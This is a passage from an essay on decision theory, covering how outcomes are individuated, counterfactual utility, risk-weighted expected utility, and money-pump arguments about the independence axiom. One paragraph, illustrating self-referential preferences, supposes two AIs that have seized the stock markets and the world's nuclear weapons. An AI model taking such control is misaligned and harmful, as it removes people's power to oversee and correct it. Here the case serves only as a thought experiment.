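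This utility function doesn't explain the agent's choices, because it only records them. A function built the same way would fit a person who chooses at random just as well, and it can't be used to predict what the agent will choose from the next menu. But it does prove that choices alone cannot show that anyone is inconsistent if we may describe outcomes however we like. A defender of fine description needs some limit on redescription that does not come from the choices that redescription is meant to justify.

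Dietrich's theory supplies a modest constraint. He considers agents whose concept of an outcome changes, for instance because they notice a distinction they had ignored. Given his axioms, the utilities of outcomes unaffected by the change may change only in scale and zero point. Suppose $10,000, $24,000 and $27,000 have utilities of 0.6, 1 and 1.05, and the agent then starts to distinguish a regretted $0 from an ordinary one. The utility of $24,000 was 8/9 of the way from that of $10,000 to that of $27,000, and it must stay there. An observer therefore cannot split the $0 to explain one choice and also revise the relative utilities of the three prizes to explain another. The rule does not limit how many ways the observer may split the $0.

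Dietrich also distinguishes two readings of an agent's "outcomes". They may be concepts that an observer ascribes to the agent, perhaps made just fine-grained enough to fit the observed choices, or they may be concepts the agent really has. According to Dietrich, mainstream economists favour the first reading and Savage had the second in mind. The emptiness objection is very serious on the first reading but has less force on the second, because a redescription can then be false if it uses concepts the agent doesn't have.

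### Broome's rule

Broome proposed his own solution in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. As Mamou states it, we count two outcomes as different when something that distinguishes them could justify preferring one to the other, and as the same otherwise. Winning $24,000 and winning $27,000 therefore count as different outcomes, but winning $24,000 with a green ticket counts as the same outcome as winning it with a yellow one, since the colour gives nobody a reason to prefer either.

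Broome's second version lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like. But it requires the agent to be indifferent between any two outcomes unless some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The green and yellow tickets then produce two outcomes with the same utility. In practice the two versions lead to the same verdicts. The second is easier to use, because we can write down every detail before deciding which ones matter.

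Whether Maurice's preferences are consistent depends on whether it is rational to prefer staying home after passing up Rome to staying home after passing up the mountains. If looking like a coward gives him a good reason for this preference, the two count as different outcomes and his preferences are consistent. If it does not, they count as the same outcome and his preferences form a forbidden cycle. The rule treats the Allais choices in the same way. A person who picks 1A and 2B obeys independence if it is reasonable to feel worse about winning nothing after refusing a certain $24,000 than about winning nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks this feeling unreasonable will count the two losses as one outcome and conclude that the choices violate independence.

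The rule answers the emptiness objection, since it leaves some sets of choices irrational however the agent describes them. But it requires judgements about which single preferences are rational, and the axioms cannot provide them. The moderate Humean, who allows any single preference and forbids only certain combinations, cannot provide them either. *Can a Humean be moderate?* argues that she must therefore reject both versions of the rule, and that without them her view collapses into that of the extreme Humean, who allows any preferences whatever. Expected utility theory was attractive partly because it did not require judgements about what people should want, but on Broome's account we need such judgements before we can apply even transitivity.

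Mamou thinks the Humean can avoid this problem. Standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a problem captures what is relevant to the agent. Whether it does is a question about the agent that we can answer without judging anyone's preferences. If the thought of cowardice never crossed Maurice's mind, distinguishing his outcomes by cowardice misrepresents him. Philip Pettit had earlier suggested that people want options for their properties. For example, John wants to see a film tonight but does not want to disappoint his mother, and going to the cinema would satisfy the first desire and frustrate the second. On this view, we should distinguish outcomes by the properties that motivate the agent, which we can identify through our everyday understanding of people. Mamou finds this appeal to everyday psychology unsupported and calls for a separate theory of how agents represent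 their options.

Even without such a theory, we usually have evidence beyond the choices in dispute. We can ask Maurice about his reasons and watch whether he tries to avoid looking timid at work. If his fear of cowardice shows up only when he needs to excuse a cycle in his preferences, we have reason to doubt it. A few people may still sincerely care, in every choice, which other options were available. Broome's rule lets us call them irrational, whereas Mamou's reply exempts anyone with enough peculiar concerns from the axioms. That exemption seems tolerable, because such people are rare and exempting them doesn't affect how the theory applies to anyone else.

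### Preferences about the world and preferences about the chooser

Fallenstein treats an outcome as a function of a complete description of the world that keeps only what matters to the agent's ultimate values. Two worlds that differ only in the arrangement of atoms in the sun normally give the same outcome.

The definition allows a simple reply to the emptiness objection. Agents could care about almost anything, but they do not care about most things, so the axioms still constrain their choices. Suppose a host will flip a fair coin and pay $10,000 for a correct bet on heads, $100 for a correct bet on tails, and $1 for a wrong bet. There is a 3% chance that the host has already left, in which case there is no game and the player gets a book regardless of the bet. Independence implies that anyone who would bet heads if the game were certain to take place should bet heads now. A player could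 avoid this conclusion by caring about how they had bet in a game that never happened, but hardly anyone cares about that.

An outside observer may find this reply too trusting, because it relies on agents to report what they care about. The reply is much better as advice to someone making a decision, since Alice gains nothing by inventing a concern that would excuse the larger bonus. If she finds on reflection that she does not care about the lost opportunity as such, she has learned that it should not affect Bob's pay.

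Fallenstein also limits what may go into an outcome, using an example of two AIs with the same beliefs and preferences. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets, and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons and guards them well. Above all, neither wants the Earth blown up. Each also wants to fill the universe with paperclips if it could itself blow up the Earth within the next month, and with staples if it could not. Carol's AI could, so it wants paperclips, while Alice's wants staples. If an accident later destroys one of them, whether paperclips or staples fill the universe depends on which AI survives, unless they have made a deal. It would be odd to describe these AIs as steering the world in the same direction.

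The trouble comes from the word "itself". Fallenstein concludes that preferences may refer to any feature of the world, but not to whichever agent is choosing. People who don't want an AI to plan their lives must therefore want no AI to do so, rather than only the AI now carrying out their wish. Alice has to work out which of two things she means. She may want Bob to get more if the company could have moved him to the new project and decided against it. Or she may want him to get more if Alice, by name, could have recommended him, but then an AI acting for her would have to consider what Alice could do and ignore what it could do itself.

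A commenter replied that two AIs running the same program could be said to steer in the same direction even if the program contains a term meaning "this agent". If we reject this description because the term refers to a different AI in each case, the commenter argued, then by the same standard the two AIs in the example never had the same preferences. Fallenstein answered that a formula containing such a term yields a goal only once we specify who is using it, and granted that the choice between the two descriptions is a matter of definition.

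The limit excludes less than it seems to. A gambler who dreads winning nothing after refusing $24,000 can restate the fear with a name and a date, as the fear that a particular person will turn down that sum on Tuesday and go home with nothing. That outcome is a feature of the world, so Fallenstein's rule allows it. Maurice can do the same with his cowardice. But the rule adds a test of sincerity, because an agent who restates a preference in the third person must be willing to have someone else act on it. A gambler who would want a friend to choose 1A on his behalf passes.

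The same discussion covered whether a menu can grow while the agent's information stays the same. One reader thought that Alice had simply learned from the e-mail that Bob's skills were in demand, and that it is normal for new knowledge to change a preference. Fallenstein agreed that her knowledge had changed, and gave this as the solution to the puzzle, but asked how anyone could construct a case in which it did not. How could an agent who can choose between A and B know exactly the same things as one who can choose among A, B and C?

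Suppose a shop offers Alice chocolate and vanilla on one day, and chocolate, vanilla and strawberry on another. She learns nothing about how much she likes chocolate or vanilla from finding out that there is strawberry. If the shop picks its flavours at random, she also can't infer anything from the menu about a shortage or the quality of the kitchen.

Random menus prevent Alice from learning anything about chocolate from the presence of strawberry, but she still knows that strawberry was available and that she passed it up, as she would with any menu she can read. If she cares only about flavours, her choice between chocolate and vanilla should not change when strawberry appears, and the ban on menu-dependent preferences rules out such a change. If she cares about what she passed up, the two days offer her different outcomes. Fallenstein's question therefore has an answer if she cares only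 about flavours, but not if she cares about what she passed up, at least while she remembers the menu.

### Utility over what would have happened

Fallenstein leaves the contents of an outcome open, but Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give outcomes a definite structure in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They start with medicine. For each patient, let y₀ be the result under the standard treatment and y₁ the result under a new drug, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Statisticians call y₀ and y₁ potential outcomes, because only one of them will occur. An ordinary utility function depends on the treatment d the doctor chooses and on its result. A counterfactual utility function, u(d; y₀, y₁), also depends on what the other treatment would have done. A doctor can use it to count killing a patient who would have lived under the other treatment as worse than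 failing to save one who would have died under either.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that such functions can lead to absurd advice. In their example, a player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The utility function gives 1 for surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed, 0.5 for surviving with the second when the first would have killed, and 0 otherwise. If the two potential results are independent, there are four cases.

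| Survives 1/6 gun | Survives 1/7 gun | Probability | Utility of choosing 1/6 | Utility of choosing 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30/42 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 5/42 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 6/42 | 0 | 0.5 |
| no | no | 1/42 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the 1/7 gun has an expected utility of 3/42, which is 1/21 less than the 5/42 for choosing the 1/6 gun. So by this function, the agent should choose the 1/6 gun, even though it is more likely to kill.

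Koch and colleagues reply that the utility function is bad for roulette but may be good elsewhere. They keep the numbers and replace the player with a judge, who can release an arrested person or demand cash bail. Without bail, 5/6 of those arrested would commit no new crime before trial, and with bail 6/7 would not. If whether a person would commit a crime with bail is independent of whether they would without it, bail prevents a new crime by 1/7 of those arrested but causes one by 5/42, who would otherwise have committed none. A judge who thinks that harm done by the state counts double will release them. This is a fair reply to the charge of absurdity, since an ordinary utility function can also give terrible advice when it represents the wrong values.

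The result is also fragile because it depends on how surviving one gun relates to surviving the other. Suppose that everyone who would survive the 1/6 gun would also survive the 1/7 gun. Each gun kills as often as before, but the second row of the table now has probability 0 and the third has 1/42. The difference becomes +1/84, and the function recommends the safer gun. We could not learn from data which table is right, because nobody plays the same round with both guns. Koch and colleagues describe a class of utility functions that avoids the problem, in which each potential outcome contributes separately to the total. When there are only two options, though, these functions recommend exactly what some ordinary utility function would, so the special concern about causing harm no longer affects the decision.

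Gelman and Mikhaeil proposed applying the utility function to each gun's survival probability instead of to individual results. Since 6/7 is greater than 5/6, this favours the safer gun. Koch and colleagues object that there are many ways to extend a function defined only for 0 and 1 to the probabilities in between, and that one equally natural extension gives −1/21 again. They also show that the proposed extension violates independence.

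#### The axioms on the larger space

Gelman and Mikhaeil also claimed that counterfactual utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Koch and colleagues say this is correct if outcomes are the results that actually occur, but that the usual theorem applies if each outcome is a package of the decision, what every decision would have led to, and any background facts about the person. Preferences over lotteries on these packages satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility function, which is unique up to scale and zero point. Ordinary utility theory is the special case in which the agent is indifferent to what the other decisions would have led to.

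They apply this to a version of the Allais problem from Kahneman and Tversky. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each of the later gambles gives a one-quarter chance of the corresponding earlier option and otherwise $0, so the reversal violates independence if outcomes are only amounts of money. If outcomes are packages, the axiom does not apply to this pair of choices, because the remaining $0 outcomes differ in which gamble the agent chose. With a regret function from the economist David Bell and independent lotteries, maximizing expected utility leads to both choices.

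The structure of the packages constrains what the agent can choose, so this is not just the labelling trick again. For a given decision, expected counterfactual utility is linear in the joint probabilities of the potential outcomes. So if an agent would choose the $3,000 lottery under each of two joint distributions, it must also choose it under any mixture of the two. If we treat the lotteries as independent, we can split the second problem as follows.

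| What the two lotteries would pay | First problem | Remainder | Second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Only the $4,000 lottery pays | 0% | 16% | 15% |
| Only the $3,000 lottery pays | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Neither pays | 0% | 64% | 60% |

The second problem is a mixture of 1/16 of the first and 15/16 of the remainder. Someone who takes the $3,000 lottery in the first problem and the $4,000 lottery in the second must therefore take the $4,000 lottery in the remainder, preferring a 16% chance of $4,000 to a 20% chance of $3,000 when the two never pay out together. An experimenter could offer people this choice, and some would surely fail the test. So even when outcomes are finely described, the axioms still rule out some patterns of choice, provided we fix what goes into an outcome and keep the same utility function from one problem to the next.

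The theorem itself still requires preferences about things nobody could do. It covers every lottery over packages, including those that would result from giving the new drug to exactly the patients who would survive only with it. Koch and colleagues call this an oracle policy, and no doctor could follow it, because a doctor never sees both potential outcomes for a patient. They include oracle policies, and comparisons between different populations, because without them the agent's preferences would not determine the utility function. Preferences among policies for a single population would leave open how the function compares one type of patient with another, and the approach relies on those comparisons.

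Oracle policies are less troubling than the impossible prizes that arise when we split the $0 in the Allais gambles. The package "won nothing, when the other choice would have paid $24,000" includes the refused offer. An oracle, who knows the result before choosing, could produce this package with any probability by sometimes choosing badly on purpose, so the lottery involves no contradiction. But someone who chose badly on purpose would not feel what an unlucky gambler feels. Potential outcomes include what would have happened but not what the agent knew. If the agent cares about its ignorance at the time of choosing, we must add that ignorance to the package, and then the oracle can no longer produce it.

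### Returning to ordinary choices

People choose between lotteries over money or health rather than lotteries over packages. Koch and colleagues describe two ways, which they call projections, of deriving these choices from preferences over lotteries on packages. The menu-dependent projection considers only the options on offer, and may use a different utility function and joint distribution for each menu. The context-dependent projection fixes a wider set of options in advance and uses the same utility function and joint distribution for every menu drawn from that set.

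The menu-dependent projection can be cyclic, as an example with three dice shows. Die A has the faces 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. An agent picks one of two dice and cares only about rolling a higher number than the other die would have. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, so the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. There is no cycle on the larger space, because "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different options there. The three options that win with probability 5/9 are equally good, and so are the three that win with probability 4/9.

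The context-dependent projection assigns each die a single expected utility, so it cannot produce a cycle. If we score each die by the expected number of the other two that it beats, each gets 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, and the agent is indifferent among them. Koch and colleagues use this projection against a recent argument by Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud, who found a similar cycle among three medical treatments. A doctor who must pick one of three treatments faces one problem with three options, which Sawant and Stensrud had split into three problems with two options each.

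The context-dependent projection guarantees only transitivity. Whether the agent prefers a to b may still depend on a third option, c, that is not on the menu. Suppose a has a utility of 1 if c would have failed and 0 if c would have succeeded, while b has a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If b succeeds half the time, its expected utility is 1/2. The agent prefers a if c has a 1/4 chance of success, because a then has an expected utility of 3/4. If c has a 3/4 chance, a's expected utility falls to 1/4 and the agent prefers b. Koch and colleagues also show that the projection can violate independence for lotteries over actual results.

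Whether the emptiness objection succeeds depends on which projection we use. If the utility function may change with every menu, we can set it to 1 for whatever the agent picks, and it only records choices. The context-dependent projection rules out some behaviour within a fixed context. If the agent's only favourite in a large menu is still available in a smaller one, the agent must choose it there too. This projection therefore cannot defend Maurice, whose choices form a cycle among three fixed options. To defend him, we need the projection that lets utility vary with the menu, and we have to give up the idea that he ranks his holidays.

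Koch and colleagues restate an earlier result about when an agent with menu-dependent utilities avoids cycles in choices between pairs. If the same utility function applies to every pair and the order of the options does not matter, the choices are transitive for all possible lotteries and correlations only when the function has the form u(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁), where h is symmetric. The second term adds the same amount whichever option the agent chooses, so regret is guaranteed not to produce cycles only when it has no effect on the choice.

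Koch and colleagues decline to say which utility functions or kinds of outcome a decision-maker ought to use. They regard these as matters of preference, ethics or law, and limit the statistician to finding the best decision once someone has settled them. This is consistent with their theorem, but it makes their answer to the emptiness objection conditional. The axioms constrain an agent only after someone has fixed the outcomes, so anyone free to choose the outcomes after seeing the behaviour can still choose ones that make it satisfy the axioms.

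### Counterfactuals as propositions

Another way to build what might have been into outcomes starts from a different decision theory, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) adds propositions about what would have happened. In the simplest case, each basic possibility contains two worlds instead of one, the actual world and the world that would have been actual if some supposition had been true.

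They want to explain the Allais choices and a puzzle about fairness together. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility theory cannot represent this preference, because an average of two numbers is never greater than both of them. Let L be the proposition that they hold the lottery. With counterfactuals included, its desirability is

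Des(L) = Des(Ann and L) × Prob(Ann | L) + Des(Bob and L) × Prob(Bob | L).

The outcome "Ann and L" includes the fact that Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. If this fact makes the outcome better than Ann getting the kidney without a lottery, and the same holds for Bob, tossing the coin can be best. Regret works similarly, since winning nothing is worse if the agent would have won £2,400 by choosing differently.

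Broome would handle both cases by adding fairness or regret to the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson agree with the general idea but think the added labels explain too little. Calling an outcome fair does not explain which feature of the lottery makes the outcome fair, and Broome needs a different label for regret. On their account, both preferences depend on a relation between what happened and what could have happened. They answer the charge of triviality by pointing out that their extension of the theory is principled and that an agent's preferences among all the propositions, including the counterfactual ones, must still satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms.

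This reply to the emptiness objection is incomplete. The axioms govern how the desirability of a proposition relates to that of the more specific propositions it covers, but an agent can still assign any desirability to each pair of worlds, including one that merely fits its past choices. The advantage of their account over Broome's is explanatory. It also avoids a problem in Savage's theory, because the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not require the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including the impossible acts.

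Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two ideas that Samuelson and others had conflated. Ethical actualism is the view that only what actually happens matters. Separability, the counterpart of the independence axiom, requires an agent comparing two options to ignore the states in which they give the same result. Neither implies the other. Given Jeffrey's other assumptions, an agent maximises expected utility, in Bradley and Stefánsson's strict sense of the term, exactly when both hold. They consider both demands unreasonable, so rather than use the richer outcomes to rescue expected utility theory, they conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

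## The view that independence should be given up

Bradley and Stefánsson gave up expected utility theory after making outcomes richer. Other critics reject it while keeping outcomes coarse. They think a rational agent may care about the shape of a whole gamble as well as the prizes in it. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post by Ihor on the forum LessWrong, argues that describing outcomes finely only makes the independence axiom impossible to violate. If outcomes are sums of money or lives saved, the axiom does forbid some choices, and Ihor thinks some of them are rational.

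Many people who violate the axioms seem to do so on purpose. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked people about both axioms and gambles, then let them revise conflicting answers. Among the patterns with a clear interpretation, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. These figures cover several axioms, not just independence, and a deliberate violation can still be irrational. But the results make it harder to dismiss the critics' preferences as mistakes.

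### A parent, a car and a coin

A parent has one car to give away and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her son (S) and giving it to her daughter (D), but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. Let F be the coin toss, ½S + ½D. Giving the car to the son for certain is the same lottery as ½S + ½S. Since S ~ D, independence implies that replacing one ½S with ½D makes the lottery neither better nor worse. It follows that S ~ F, which contradicts her preference for the toss.

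The economist Peter Diamond used a case like this in 1967 to argue against applying the axiom to a society's choices. Mark Machina, another economist, later told it as a story about Mom, who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin.

Fallenstein defends independence by comparing preferences with beliefs. If one of an experiment's two possible results would make a plan more attractive to the agent and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should already find the plan more attractive than it does. She answers the coin toss example by saying that a parent who cares how she decides should include the method of deciding in the outcome. Critch (2010), in *VNM expected utility theory*, considers this the most natural repair. Let S′ and D′ be the outcomes in which the son or the daughter gets the car through a coin toss. The toss is then ½S′ + ½D′, and if S′ and D′ are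 slightly better than S and D, the parent can prefer the toss without violating the axiom.

Critch, who wrote under the name Academian, warns that this repair undermines the theorem. The proof assumes that the agent does not care where the probabilities come from. The theorem would also need lotteries that nobody could offer, as with the regretted $0. One example is D′ for certain, which is impossible because a toss that the daughter is sure to win is not fair. Critch recommends Bolker's axioms instead, which do not assume that the source of chance is irrelevant but determine the utilities less precisely.

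Critch also suggests reading the theorem's preferences as strong preferences only. The parent's indifference between S, D and F then means that she would not give up anything important to get one rather than another. She may still toss a coin to break the tie. But she must not prefer a lottery over S if it gives each child a 49% chance of the car and leaves a 2% chance that neither gets it. Ihor objects that this allows only very weak preferences for fairness. The objection seems right, since a parent who would accept that 2% risk to treat her children equally does not seem confused.

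### Theories without the axiom

By 2000, economists had devised more than ten alternatives to expected utility theory, most of them meant to describe how people behave (Starmer, *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, 2000). In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defended an alternative she calls risk-weighted expected utility as a theory of rational choice.

List a gamble's possible results from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. We can calculate its expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst result and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak applies a function r to those chances:

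REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the agent gives less weight to the chance of an improvement and more to the worst result. One reader of Ihor's post summarised Buchak's reasoning by comparing the possible future selves a gamble creates to a population. An agent may care more about the worst-off of these selves, just as we may care more about the worst-off people in a society.

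The function r(p) = (p + p⁴)/2 produces the Allais choices if $0, $24,000 and $27,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 1.05.

| Gamble | Chance of winning, p | r(p) | Utility of prize | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 33/34 | 0.929 | 1.05 | 0.975 |
| 2A | 0.34 | 0.177 | 1 | 0.177 |
| 2B | 0.33 | 0.171 | 1.05 | 0.179 |

The agent chooses 1A and 2B, and no outcome includes regret. Going from certainty to a 33/34 chance reduces r by 7.1%, while going from 34% to 33% reduces it by only 3.3%. The larger prize makes up for the second reduction but not the first. As with regret, this works only if the agent values the two prizes almost equally. With this r, the utility of $27,000 must be between about 1.034 and 1.076. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount would choose 1B and 2B.

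No power of p, including the simpler function p², can produce these choices. If r(p) = pᵏ, both steps multiply r by (33/34)ᵏ. Let v be the utility of $27,000. Preferring 1A requires (33/34)ᵏ·v < 1, but preferring 2B requires (33/34)ᵏ·v > 1. However, p² does work for Allais's own figures. If nothing, 100 million francs and 500 million francs have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the first risky gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, less than the 1 for the certain prize. In the second choice, the 10% chance of 500 million is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, and the 11% chance of 100 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121.

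The formula shows that the Allais choices can follow a consistent rule, but we still need a reason to adopt a function of this shape. Ihor's reason is that a large safety net allows an agent to take more risk with the rest of a gamble, but a commenter pointed out that Allais choosers do the opposite. They play safe when the shared 89% chance gives them a fortune, and take the risk when it gives them nothing. Mongin argues that Allais was less concerned with whether each choice was rational than with whether the agent was rational as a person. This may be why Allais did not think his subjects needed such a reason.

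Buchak's theory does not favour the toss. Giving the car to either child has the same utility, so the formula has no improvement to weight, and the toss is worth exactly as much as either sure outcome. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, has proposed a theory called geometric rationality that does favour the toss. The agent has several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1. It finds the expected utility of a lottery under each function and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the results. Suppose the parent has one function for each child, which is 1 if that child gets the car and 0.2 otherwise. Giving the car to the daughter is worth √(1 × 0.2), or about 0.45. The toss gives each child an expected utility of 0.6, so it is worth √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6.

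Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta, and the husband prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston. But the husband has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, which he would love, and they decide to move to Atlanta if he does not get it. Some made-up utilities reproduce these choices.

| | Wife | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 |
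| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 |

Taken alone, Boston is worth 0.40 to the couple and Atlanta about 0.35. When both plans include an 80% chance of California, the one that falls back on Atlanta is worth about 0.61 and the one that falls back on Boston about 0.59. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which independence does not allow. Their reason is easy to understand, since the high chance of California already favors the husband.

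### The money pump

The usual argument against all these preferences is that they cost the agent money. Read the Sequences turns the Allais choices into a game. At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise, the prize at 12:05 depends on a switch. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B pays $27,000 with probability 33/34. Suppose the player prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A, and will pay a penny to act on each preference.

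1. Before noon, the switch is at A, which gives a 34% chance of $24,000. Setting B would give a 33% chance of $27,000. The player prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch.
2. The die shows 12, so the game continues.
3. Setting A now gives $24,000 for certain, and B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The player prefers A and pays another penny to move the switch back.
4. The player collects $24,000, having paid two cents to leave the switch where it started.

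A player who thinks ahead will avoid this. They know they will return the switch to A if the game continues, so they have no reason to pay for B before noon. But Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that a player with foresight can still lose money needlessly. Suppose the switch starts at B. Before noon, the player can pay a penny to lock it there. If they refuse and the game continues, they can move it to A for free. The player knows that they would move it, so refusing amounts to choosing 2A. They would rather have 2B minus a penny, so they pay. But they could have had 2B for free by refusing the lock and then leaving the switch alone.

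This trap works against the version of the Allais gambles with $24,000 and $27,000, because the player's preference between 1A and 1B directly contradicts the one between 2A and 2B. Allais's original gambles need a longer argument, which Gustafsson (2020) gives for a version with dollar prizes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

| Gamble | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
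|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | certain | – |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Suppose an agent chooses between gambles 1 and 2 if a fair coin lands heads, and between gambles 3 and 4 if it lands tails. An agent with Allais's preferences wants 1 after heads and 4 after tails, and would presumably pay a dollar to get the gamble it wants in either case. Before the toss, this plan gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus a dollar in every case. The opposite plan, gamble 2 after heads and gamble 3 after tails, gives the same chances without the dollar payment, so the agent pays a dollar for chances it could have had for free.

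This argument works even if no one exploits the agent. It relies on the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if their results can be paired so that both results in each pair are equally probable and the first gamble's is always better. Buchak accepts a stronger principle, so she cannot object to this one. The argument also assumes that, both before and after the toss, a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers another available one, where its preferences after the toss depend only on the results that are still possible. Critics of independence have to reject this assumption.

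The argument also covers the Ellsberg urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two choices they face. Whichever colour is drawn, their preferred plan and the opposite plan each have a one-half probability of winning, so paying for the preferred plan is a waste. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) gives a simpler argument against such preferences, which does not assume that agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

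Establishing the whole independence axiom requires stronger assumptions than these arguments use. Gustafsson describes an odd theory in which some outcomes are good, some are neutral, and some cancel an equal chance of a good one. An agent following this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but is indifferent between a 50% chance of the good outcome and a 50% chance of the neutral one if the alternative in both cases is a cancelling outcome. This violates independence, but the agent never has the opposed strict preferences that the simple trap requires. To rule out the theory, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. The simpler arguments are still enough for the Allais choices.

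### Sticking to the plan

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions on choices made over time. An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plans it makes. It is consequentialist, in the decision-theoretic sense, if each choice depends only on what is still possible. An agent that rejects independence can therefore remain dynamically consistent if it also rejects consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 as resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the best plan for the whole game and carries it out. In the game with the switch, it plans to keep setting B and refuses to move to A at 12:05, so it loses no money.

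What the agent wants at 12:05 is less clear. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, if the agent still prefers $24,000 for certain, it acts against its own preference by keeping the switch at B. If making the plan has changed its preference, it avoids the trap only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to defend. If planning somehow makes it unable to move the switch, it has an option that the original game did not include, and the organiser can charge a high price for using it.

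A resolute agent could instead care about keeping to its plan, and so prefer "$27,000 with probability 33/34, as planned" to the same gamble without a plan. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply at 12:05. He accepts that this is a substantive claim about what people may rationally want. His argument therefore depends on the kind of judgement that Broome's rule requires, and independence cannot be defended on purely formal grounds here.

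In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related doubt about money pumps in general. They need the same outcome to occur at several points in a game. If outcomes include everything the agent cares about, they may include facts about its earlier choices, and the game may then be impossible. He suggests testing decision rules on an agent who cares only about money. If a rule makes that agent lose money unnecessarily, it cannot be the right rule for everyone. He offers this only as a sketch, but it suggests that the money pump is the greatest problem for the critics discussed here, who keep outcomes coarse and drop the axiom. An agent who dreads winning nothing after refusing $24,000 can at least reply that the game's prizes are misdescribed.

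Ihor revived the dispute in a 2026 post, arguing that independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation but not necessary, because both resolute agents and agents who foresee their own later choices can escape the money pump. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that agents who foresee their later choices do not escape. By the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, and this happens to the player who pays to lock the switch. Ihor conceded the point and added a correction, but still held that resolute agents are safe.

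Thornley also raised the dilemma about acting against a preference or changing it. In response, Ihor described an investor who wants only the highest long-run growth in wealth at every step, and so never acts against a preference or changes one. This example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Several commenters doubted that such an investor violates independence. They argued that an investor whose goal never changes may be maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is an ordinary expected utility. Ihor replied that maximising long-run growth differs from maximising expected log wealth when gains add up instead of compounding.

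Another commenter objected that a resolute agent passes up an option at 12:05 that it would rather have, and that the money pump was supposed to be bad for the same reason. This seems to be the main difficulty for resolute agents. They are safe from exploitation, but to show that they are rational, we need an account of their preferences at 12:05 on which they want to keep the switch at B.

### Counting risks already borne

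Machina (1989) gives such an account in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Mom tosses her coin, and Abigail wins. Benjamin reminds Mom that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss again. Mom refuses because he has had his chance. She wanted both children to have a fair chance, and they have had it, so she has not changed her mind or acted against her wishes.

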